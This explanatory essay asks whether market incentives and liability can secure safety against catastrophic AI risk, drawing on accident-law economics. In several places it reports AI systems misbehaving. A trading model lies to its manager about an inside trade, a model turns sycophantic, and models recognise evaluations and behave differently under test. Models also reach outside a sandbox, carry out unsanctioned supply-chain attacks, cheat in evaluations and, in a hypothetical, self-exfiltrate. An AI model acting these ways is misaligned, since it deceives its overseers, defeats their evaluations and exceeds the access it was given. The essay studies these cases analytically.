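# Can markets supply safety against catastrophic AI risks? Where the argument from market failure holds and where it fails

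## How markets produce safety, and what makes some risks harder than others

Firms spend money on safety measures that no law requires. An airline maintains its aircraft partly because passengers would avoid a carrier whose planes crashed, and a warehouse owner installs sprinklers partly because the fire insurer then charges less. Market-supplied safety is protection that firms provide because it is profitable. Economists have a well-developed account of when it is enough, based mostly on ordinary hazards such as cars, boilers and fuel tankers. That account is now relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the accidents researchers fear from these models would harm people who never bought anything from the developer, and would cost more than the developer is worth.

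### The accident model

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) sets out the standard model. A firm chooses a care level, x, which is what it spends or gives up to make an accident less likely. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm H, so the expected harm is p(x)H. The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

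In Shavell's example, an accident would cause harm of 100. The last column below extends the example to a firm that expects to bear only half of that harm.

| Care level | Cost of care, x | Chance of accident, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)H | Total cost to society | Cost to a firm that bears half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
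| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2. Moderate care leaves a one-in-ten chance of an accident, which is worth tolerating on these numbers. The market has failed if the firm skipped care that would have saved society more than it cost, and an accident alone doesn't prove that.

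A firm that must pay for all the harm faces society's total as its own bill, and it picks moderate care without any need for public spirit. A firm that pays for none of the harm takes no care, and the total cost comes to 15 instead of 13. In between, the firm minimises x plus only the part of p(x)H that will come back to it. If half comes back, no care is the cheapest course, at 7.5 against 8. The tipping point is 60 per cent, because moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm. (The jump from moderate care to none is an artefact of having three levels to choose from. With a continuous choice, care would shade down as the firm's share fell.)

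The same gap distorts how much a firm produces. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make, plus 2 for care, and even a careful producer causes strangers an expected harm of 3. If the producer bears the cost of that harm, competition sets the price at 15, and only people who value the product at more than 15 buy it. If the producer does not bear it, the price is 12, and a customer who values the product at 13 buys something whose full cost is 15. Economists call the missing 3 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For AI, the corresponding decision is whether to train or release a model at all, as distinct from which precautions to take.

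### How harm comes back to the firm, and whose harm it is

A firm's incentive to prevent accidents then depends on how much of the harm it bears itself. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous buy less of it or pay less for it. A damaged reputation spreads the loss to the firm's other products and its future business. Investors who expect accidents want a higher return or don't invest. Courts can order the firm to compensate its victims. In an encyclopedia entry, *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell shows that an insurer able to observe a firm's care will charge a premium equal to the expected harm, p(x)H, so extra care saves the firm money before any accident happens. Some accidents would also injure or kill the firm's own staff, managers and owners.

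Several of these routes work well only when the victim is the customer. In the example above, a careless producer can sell the product for 10 but leaves an expected harm of 9, while a careful one charges 12 and leaves an expected harm of 3. If the harm falls on the buyer, and the buyer knows the risk, the careless version costs 19 in total and the careful one 15, so the careful producer wins the sale without help from a court. Shavell notes that the same reasoning covers employees, who can demand higher wages for work they know is dangerous. If the harm falls on a stranger instead, the buyer compares only the prices, 10 and 12, and buys from the careless producer.

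Customer harm is harm to a product's buyer or user (economists call it a "product accident"), and third-party harm is harm to people who neither made nor bought the product (a "non-product accident"). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this distinction to AI accidents. A user who follows a model's bad advice suffers customer harm. So does a company whose AI coding agent brings down its systems by introducing a bug into a core platform, although the outage can also affect others. A developer whose model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted text causes third-party harm. Reviewing the theoretical literature, Trout finds that market pressure partly substitutes for liability in cases of customer harm, but does so much less for third-party harm.

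Stock-market evidence on pollution fits that pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms caught breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties alone would explain. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work with newer data and also found no significant reputational penalty on average.

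### Five features of the hardest risks

Five features make a risk hard for markets to handle: the harm falls on third parties, the accident is rare, the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the danger is hard to see in advance, and the losses are correlated (they strike many parties at once) or irreversible.

When disasters are rare, a careless firm can look like a careful one. If skimping on safety carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, a firm that skimps has a 98 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without one, with lower costs than its careful rival throughout. Customers, investors and insurers who judge by the record cannot tell the two apart. They could rely on inspections instead, but inspectors often cannot see the hazard in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation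 gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. It also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

Insolvency caps what a firm can lose, so a firm may not pay the full cost of a very large harm. Insurers usually manage risk by averaging losses over many policyholders, which is less effective when the losses are correlated. One source of correlation in AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other sectors, so a single fault can spread through all of them at once. A firm that survives a small accident can change its practice, and its competitors can copy the change, but if the harm is large and irreversible, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson.

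A risk with only some of these features can still be manageable. An airliner crash is rare and does great harm, but most of the people who die in it bought tickets, investigators can usually find the cause from the wreckage, and one crash does not cause the rest of the fleet to crash. A core meltdown at a nuclear plant is harder to manage because the victims are mainly the plant's neighbours.

Three AI cases show how the features combine. The first is an engineered pathogen that someone makes with a model's help. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The victims of such a pathogen would have no dealings with the developer, the damage could exceed any company's assets, and nobody could recall the pathogen once it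 had spread. Customer pressure ordinarily pushes developers to give people the help they ask for, and here the dangerous customer is one who gets that help.

A large cyberattack has most of the same features in a milder form. It can hit thousands of organisations that run the same software, and most of them will have no contract with the developer whose model the attackers used. But smaller attacks happen constantly, so firms and insurers have a record to learn from, and much of the damage is financial and can be repaired.

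Loss of control over a model is the hardest risk to classify. In Trout's example, a model that is still in testing, and that no customer has used, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The damage in that case is bounded, and Trout sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a comparatively modest $100 million. In the cases that worry researchers most, no one regains control, and no firm, insurer or court could compensate for the harm.

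### Whether competition for customers will solve alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. One view holds that ordinary market incentives will produce it. A model that deceives its users or ignores instructions is a bad product, so companies competing to sell useful and reliable models will solve alignment as a by-product, without special regulation or coordination.

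A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, gives the commercial half of the argument. It argues that companies that fail to give customers what they want lose out to companies that do, so market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than the developers' own values will. But the post assumes the technical problem is solved, so it is much more relevant to whose wishes a controllable model would follow than to whether competition will make models controllable.

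Decker makes the technical half of the argument in *AI Alignment is the Default*, which holds that "An aligned AI is simply a capable one". In Decker's view, the methods that make a model better at its tasks also align it. Decker expects progress to resemble that in aviation, where engineers find a fault, fix it, test for the next one and build in redundancy, without a general theory of why aeroplanes crash. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga relies more on observation than analogy, writing that today's models seem well-meaning and a little naive, and that alignment with the user's intent is "basically happening" already.

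Much of what makes an AI model safe also makes it pleasant to use, and competition can encourage firms to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model in which several firms, such as travel agencies, build chatbots on one provider's language model. Each firm loses money when its chatbot offends customers or gives them unqualified legal advice. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may spend too little, because it has to bargain over fees and captures only part of the value that its safety work creates for the firms. But the formal model covers only accidents whose costs already fall on the firms, and Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

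The aviation analogy also supports Decker's argument less than he needs. His example of a fix is that after an engine fails from metal fatigue, "we mandate inspections", and a mandate is usually a public rule. Crashes are also visible, and the industry survives them. A commenter on the post raised a different problem, which is that developers who train a model to behave well cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what behaviour they expect to see. If that is right, customers cannot tell either, so they will not pay extra for a model whose goals have changed.

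Another forum post, *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, distinguishes alignment windfalls, which are safety work that also improves the product, from alignment taxes, which are safety work that only costs money. Companies under competitive pressure will pursue windfalls eagerly and treat taxes as inefficiencies to eliminate. The by-product view is sound for windfalls, but whether it holds for catastrophic risk depends on how much of the necessary work is a tax, which nobody has measured.

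The *International AI Safety Report* is the most widely backed statement of the opposing view. Bengio and colleagues write that the market "may create a mismatch" between what companies have reason to spend on reducing AI risk and what would be best for society. Their reasons closely follow the accident model. Many of the harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It is unclear how far existing liability law would apply. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose ground to a less cautious rival. The report claims only that a mismatch is possible, and developers did add safeguards in 2025 even though most risk management in the field is still voluntary. There is still little evidence on how well those safeguards work.

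Drug development shows that fierce competition need not ruin safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the industry's record to strict approval rules, heavy liability, insurance, and patients' and doctors' strong preference for proven medicines, and finds most of these missing or weak in AI. Only some of these are market incentives, so the drug industry is evidence for markets working inside a legal framework, which is close to what the more careful advocates of market methods propose. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) want insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors to turn AI risk into financial risk for the companies that create it. They call the unpriced risk a market failure and do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

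*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a model that gives some support to both views. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent can divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. The agent values both its firm's profit and its score on that task. When agents divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives agents a reason to shift capacity back to it. Prices therefore restrain misbehaviour, at least in agents that already care about profit.

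A second force works against the first. Total diversion across the economy raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. The loss would cut profits but not the agents' scores, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents and they divert even more. Each firm is too small to affect the total, so it takes the probability as given. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. To see which is more plausible, Pinter asked frontier AI models to estimate the parameters. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and their adverse scenarios gave much larger losses. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory, and AI models' estimates of AI agents' misbehaviour are weak evidence in either direction.

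## The safety that customers pay for, and the safety they cannot see

Customers will pay for safety when it protects them and they can recognise it. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and reduces the user's expected accident losses by $100. Informed buyers will pay the extra $25, so a manufacturer that leaves the guard off loses sales. But if buyers think the guard will save them only $20, they will choose the cheaper saw without it, and the manufacturer that includes the guard will lose sales.

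Polinsky and Shavell use this reasoning to question product liability, the branch of law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products do to customers. Lawsuits are an expensive way to improve safety, because on average the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive. If buyers and regulators have already pushed firms to design products carefully, lawsuits add little beyond their cost. Polinsky and Shavell therefore consider the case for product liability weak for many widely sold products, in which journalists and regulators have the most reason to look for defects.

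Customers can punish a firm severely. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and it recovered only to 24 per cent after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 per cent after an E. coli outbreak in 1996. Audi's American sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later found the drivers at fault. As the Audi case shows, customers act on what they believe about a product. Those beliefs can overstate or understate the danger. Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to respond much less when the harm is small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed.

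Their evidence that lawsuits add little safety comes from industries with active regulators. Makers of small aircraft, for instance, saw their liability costs rise about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, and researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase. But federal officials also set standards for building and maintaining those aircraft. The finding therefore shows that lawsuits added little to markets and regulation combined, not how well markets would have done alone. It is a poor guide to frontier AI, because no regulator certifies frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

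The argument also covers only harm to customers, because a firm rarely loses sales when it injures strangers. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, though revenue in a single quarter also depends on the oil price, so this is more an illustration than a test. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

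### When buyers cannot judge quality

Later economists dropped the assumption that buyers know the risk. Trout summarises their results, drawing largely on reviews by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum. The less buyers know about a product's safety, the further firms' care tends to fall below the socially best level. A firm recovers the cost of a precaution only if buyers can tell its product from a rival's that lacks it. Otherwise, both products sell at the same price and the careful firm earns less.

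Reputation can partly make up for this. Suppose a firm saves c a year by skipping a precaution, customers have a probability q of finding out in that year, and the firm then loses future profits worth V. Skipping the precaution loses the firm money on average if qV is larger than c. If the precaution costs $3 million a year and customers have a 10 per cent chance of finding out that it is missing, it is worth keeping when the firm would lose more than $30 million in future profits. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the loss would have to be more than $3 billion.

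The effect of competition depends on what buyers can see. Where products are close substitutes and firms can win customers by being visibly safer, they may spend more on safety than is socially worthwhile, because part of each firm's gain is only business taken from a rival. Firms whose products are poor substitutes behave more like monopolists and may spend too little on safety. Trout reports that reputation, by contrast, becomes less effective as competition increases. A possible reason, based on the inequality, is that a firm with thin profit margins has a smaller V to protect.

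Leading AI developers have a very large V because they expect enormous future profits, and their customers include companies that can move to a competitor. A developer whose model regularly gave users dangerous advice would have a lot to lose, and so many people use these models that somebody would notice. But if a model behaves well in ordinary use and badly only in rare circumstances, q may be close to zero, and even a very large V then gives the developer little incentive to make the model safer.

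### The case that safe AI sells

The best example of safety work that paid for itself is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kinds of answers they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes its largest commercial benefit as helpfulness. A model trained this way interprets a request sensibly and responds to it, while a model without this training tends just to continue the text. The training also makes offensive replies less likely. A company that cared only about revenue would have adopted the method for these benefits.

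This is an alignment windfall, although a strict definition would also require the work to raise profits within about a year, because many young companies plan about that far ahead. There are other candidates. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, breaks research tasks into small steps that users can check, and its customers value this because their reputations depend on the answers. Tools that let engineers inspect a model's internal workings may help them find faults of every kind.

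Business customers have particular reasons to want reliability. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model which copes well with unfamiliar inputs can be used in higher-stakes work, such as surgical robotics or driverless cars, so research that improves this ability opens new markets. An unreliable model can also damage its owner's reputation, as happened to Microsoft when its newly launched Bing chatbot threatened users under an alter ego called "Sydney".

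The commercial value of alignment could also grow as models become more capable. A company could hardly sell a model for use across the economy if it could not ensure that the model would obey the law, and its own board might refuse to release a system that experts thought could cause a disaster. On this argument, whoever finds a convincing solution to alignment gets access to a huge market that others cannot enter. But the argument depends on boards, governments and journalists recognising the danger before release. A government that blocks a model is imposing a public rule, so this part of the argument relies on more than the market.

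### What approval leaves out

Human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. Delaney and colleagues note that chatbots often claim to share whatever opinion a user has expressed. The problem gets worse as tasks get harder, because the people giving feedback can no longer tell whether an answer is right. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

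Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated job as a stock trader, with instructions to make money and obey the law. The model received an inside tip and made a profitable trade on it. When its simulated manager asked for the reasoning, it invented an innocent explanation. A real customer who saw only the profit and the explanation would have been satisfied.

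Commerce therefore rewards a developer for making a model appear to do what its users want. Usually the cheapest way is to make the model do it, which is why so much safety work pays. But this incentive doesn't ensure safety when a model has goals that rarely show in its behaviour, or when a satisfied user employs it to hurt somebody else. Customers may also keep paying for something that hurts them, so a user's dependence on a chatbot is good for the developer's business in the short run. *Brainrot*, whose full title calls deskilling and addiction "overlooked AI risks", is about harms of this kind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites lawsuits against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, over bots that the plaintiffs called addictive by design.

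OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 shows customer pressure causing a problem and then helping to fix it. The update reached ChatGPT users on 25 April and made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. In trials before the full release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead.

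Public complaints helped end the flattery that customers' ratings had encouraged. Three days was too short for lost subscriptions to have forced the decision, so OpenAI was probably reacting to criticism and expected losses. The correction was quick because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, anyone could post an example, and the company could easily restore the old version. None of these conditions would hold for a fault that appeared once in a million conversations, or only when a model had access to a company's servers.

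### What AI companies choose to study

If commercial incentives shape safety work, companies should concentrate on research that improves their products and neglect research that doesn't. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested a similar hypothesis. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best. They then judged how much each category of research would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

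| Research area | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful models and fewer offensive replies |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | 19 | Easier hiring, and insights that may improve later models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Access to higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Support for safety claims and for compliance |
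| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Possible loss of capability, since useful agents also pursue goals persistently |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products, though some methods are still theoretical |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 | Little for current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Fewer embarrassing leaks, and wider deployment |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little, with a risk of alarm and liability |
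| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Better cooperation between agents, but unclear blame for failures |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, beyond the ability to deploy such models |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to take up for commercial reasons: model organisms, safe interaction between AI systems, and safety by design. They also found a perverse incentive against research on model organisms. If a company builds a deceptive model to study deception, it creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which may make a court more likely to find it negligent later. The company can therefore be better off financially if it doesn't do the research.

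The pattern mostly fits the commercial explanation, but interpretability is harder to explain this way. It was the second-largest area even though most customers never see the results. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it attracts talented recruits, or that Anthropic, which produced most of the papers, simply cares about it. They left companies' values out of their analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics.

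Publications are also an uncertain measure of how much research companies do. Companies may keep robustness research secret from attackers and profitable methods secret from competitors. The search missed some relevant work by Google DeepMind on interactions between AI systems because the titles lacked the right keywords or the lead author worked elsewhere.

More recent work suggests that some gaps have narrowed. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published an open-source model organism, a comparison of lie-detection methods and a set of tools for testing control. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind papers on whether models can act stealthily or evade monitors, and on how to reduce sycophancy. Delaney and colleagues had predicted more work on control and honesty, and said Anthropic might continue its work on model organisms despite the general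 incentives against it.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a much larger count from 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, though the data for 2026 were incomplete. The model labelled 2,328 of them as safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The largest topic was interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, with 457. There were 34 papers on scheming and deception, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms.

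That count covers all researchers, most of them outside the leading companies, so it does not directly update the earlier one. But control and model organisms are nearly as rare among the conference papers as they were among the companies' papers, even though university researchers don't sell chatbots. Commercial incentives are therefore probably only part of the reason for the neglect. These topics may also be hard to study without access to the best models, or too new to have reached the conferences. Conference papers also leave out the blog posts and reports where much of this work appears.

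Strauss and colleagues looked at a different gap. They searched the titles and abstracts of 383 safety and reliability papers, published by five large AI companies from January 2020 to March 2025, for high-stakes topics such as medical and financial use, persuasion, misinformation and hallucination. Only 4 per cent of the company papers dealt with these topics, against 6 per cent of papers from six leading universities. Many of these are harms to customers, the kind that markets should handle best. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to avoid publicising faults in products they sell. The companies may well be fixing such faults privately, but unpublished work gives buyers little help in comparing products.

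Buyers also cannot judge a company's commitment to safety from its publications. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Finke classified 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles, and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One commenter pointed out that the search had missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work. Another objected that companies rarely publish their work on making frontier models more capable, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of all their research goes to safety.

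### Models that recognise a test

Buyers could ignore publications and look at how models behave in tests. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security reported in November 2026, look like a clear success. Anthropic placed its models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened so that a model could reach outside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent. A company about to give an AI agent access to its systems would pay for that difference.

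However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in the institute's own test.

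A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, a the rate at which it misbehaves in those runs, and b the rate in the others. The tester measures

sa + (1 − s)b.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1 per cent of tests and suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of them. If suspicion makes no difference, it also misbehaves 3.1 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour occurs in the other 4 per cent of tests, and the rate there is 0.031 divided by 0.04, or about 78 per cent. The same test result is compatible with both rates.

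This combines figures from two different tests, so it shows how large the error could be but does not estimate the true rate. A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 3.3 per cent in the sandbox test, which is some evidence for the reassuring interpretation. If Opus 5.5 was among the models that voiced suspicion less often, suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. However, a model can suspect a test without saying so, which leaves the comparison inconclusive.

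Delaney and colleagues explain the worry about AI test results with the example of Volkswagen, which built cars that emitted less pollution in official tests than on the road. Drivers had no easy way to notice, and the extra pollution mostly harmed other people. Volkswagen's engineers set out to deceive the testers, but an AI developer may unintentionally produce a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer may then be as uncertain as its customers about what a good score means.

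Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. The result shows that a newer commercial model can be worse than its predecessors on a measure that ordinary users never see. In July the institute had also found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

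### What a buyer can judge

A buyer's own experience is better evidence of frequent faults than a published score. A company that has used a coding agent for six months knows how often the agent introduces bugs or misreports its work. Large customers can keep logs, run two competing products on the same work and switch to the better one. Markets should therefore continue to improve the everyday reliability of AI models.

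Customers learn much less from experience about rare faults. A customer that has checked 10,000 tasks and found no sabotage can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided it would have recognised sabotage and future tasks resemble past ones. Many customers could accept that risk. But if all customers together ran ten million such tasks a day, the same rate would allow up to 3,000 acts of sabotage a day. Each customer can therefore make a sensible decision about its own risk while the total risk remains unacceptable to everyone else.

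According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, safety increasingly depends on being able to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Customers can monitor their own use but usually have to rely on the developer or an outside specialist for the rest. Independent certification could give customers some of the information they lack, and firms would then have more reason to compete on safety that customers cannot check themselves.

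Even if customers had better information, the price of a model would not reflect the harm it could do to outsiders. A hospital choosing between two models that summarise patients' notes equally well could know that one developer had spent heavily to stop other customers from using its model to design a pathogen, and still buy the cheaper one.

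## When the damage is larger than the firm

A developer's customers ignore harm to strangers, but a court can order the developer to pay for it. However, the court can collect only what the firm has. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analyzed how this affects safety.

### The cap on a firm's losses

Suppose a firm has assets A, and the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes. After an accident it pays H or A, whichever is smaller, so it chooses the care level x that minimises

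x + p(x) · min(H, A).

Suppose a firm with assets A spends x on care, and an accident causing harm H then happens with probability p(x). Society wants to minimise x + p(x)H. A firm that is liable for the harm minimises x + p(x)min(H, A), because it can't pay more than it has. The two sums are identical as long as the firm can pay for the harm in full. Once H exceeds A, the firm's sum no longer depends on H, so the prospect of an accident ten times worse gives the firm no further reason to take care.

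In the earlier example, an accident did harm of 100, and moderate care was worth buying for any firm that expected to bear at least 60. A firm with assets of 70 therefore takes the right amount of care, even though an accident would leave 30 of the damage unpaid. If the harm doubles to 200, high care becomes best for society, at a total cost of 22 against 23 for moderate care. The firm still takes moderate care because its own costs have not changed.

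The cap does even more to discourage precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a system could shut down every copy of a misused model within an hour, cutting the harm from an attack from $5 trillion to $2 trillion. A developer that would go bankrupt either way would save nothing by building it.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a version of the argument by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later announced that he was joining OpenAI (*That Untravell'd World*, 2026). In Ball's example, someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, so the lawsuits would bankrupt it several times over. Ball concluded that a developer has "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if doing so is costly today.

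Baker agrees about the cap but thinks "little incentive" is too vague, and quantifies the incentive. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected harm is $500 million. Much of a company's market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, so Baker assumes that an $800 billion company fails once it owes $400 billion. With its loss capped at that amount, the company's expected loss is $40 million, or 8 per cent of the expected harm.

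### From weaker incentives to less safety

A firm with 8 per cent of the right incentive may provide more than 8 per cent of the right level of safety. Firms take the cheapest and most effective precautions first, and even a weak incentive may be enough to justify those.

Baker illustrates this with a curve of diminishing returns. His figures fit a curve on which every $20 million of spending cuts the chance of the attack to a tenth of what it was:

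p(x) = p₀e^(−x/k), where p₀ is 1 in 10,000 and k is about $8.7 million.

A firm keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. On this curve, that happens when its remaining expected loss equals k. The table applies this rule to Baker's case and to larger stakes.

| What the firm can lose | Spending on safety | Remaining chance of the attack | Remaining expected harm | Total cost to society |
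|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | $500 million |
| $400 billion | $13 million | 1 in 46,000 | $109 million | $122 million |
| $800 billion | $19 million | 1 in 92,000 | $54 million | $74 million |
| $2 trillion | $27 million | 1 in 230,000 | $22 million | $49 million |
| $5 trillion (all the harm) | $35 million | 1 in 576,000 | $9 million | $44 million |

With $400 billion at stake, the firm spends a bit over a third of the ideal amount. That still cuts the total cost to society from $500 million to $122 million, about 83 per cent of the possible saving. (Baker describes the $122 million as the risk that remains, but it includes the $13 million spent on safety.)

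Baker's cap may also be too low. If the company fails when it owes $400 billion, its victims collect no more than that, but its shareholders lose the whole $800 billion. A company run for its shareholders would therefore act as if it had $800 billion at stake, and the saving would rise to 93 per cent.

Khomyn, in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, goes much further than Baker, arguing that without mandatory safety standards companies will lose money on their investments in safety. The cap alone doesn't imply that, since in Baker's example the first $13 million spent on safety saves the firm about $31 million in expected losses.

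The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose the only effective precaution costs $100 million and eliminates the risk. Society would gain $400 million, but a firm with $800 billion at stake would save only $80 million, so it would do nothing. Nobody has measured the curve for frontier AI, but a firm that has to redesign its training methods or delay a release may be closer to this case than to Baker's smooth curve.

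Bankruptcy can also make care cheaper. Beard pointed this out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990), which Trout discusses. Money that a firm spends on care is money that its victims could otherwise have collected. If the firm pays for care out of the assets it stands to lose, it minimises

x + p(x)(A − x).

The firm would lose its last dollar anyway if the accident happened, so spending that dollar on care effectively costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the chance of an accident. At a 20 per cent chance, a dollar of care costs 80 cents, and in theory a firm with few assets could take too much care. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the dollar costs 99.99 cents, so the discount is negligible for rare catastrophes, as Shavell noted. The discount also gives the firm an extra reason only to make an accident less likely, not to make one less severe.

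### When Texas drillers had to buy cover

The best evidence that the cap changes behaviour comes from the oil industry. Between 1996 and 2002, four-fifths of Texas drillers had revenue of about $1 million a year or less, and they could escape the cost of pollution or an abandoned well by going bankrupt. In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every operator to obtain a bond, an insurer's guarantee that money would be available for environmental costs. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each bond's price on the driller's finances and safety record.

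In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the timing of the rule to measure its effects. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when its annual licence came up for renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had to hold a bond with that of similar firms that did not yet need one.

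In the year the rule took effect, 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of operators left the industry, up from 16.5 per cent the year before, according to estimates in Boomhower's online appendix. Among the largest fifth, the rate barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent. Oil and gas production by the smaller four-fifths fell by about 5 per cent. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production, and some high-cost drilling that may have done more harm than good stopped altogether.

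Environmental damage fell as well. Together, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent. The American Economic Association reports that small drillers accounted for the improvement, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, as the theory predicts for firms that could already pay for the damage they caused. Part of the improvement came from the worst performers leaving the industry rather than from firms changing their practices.

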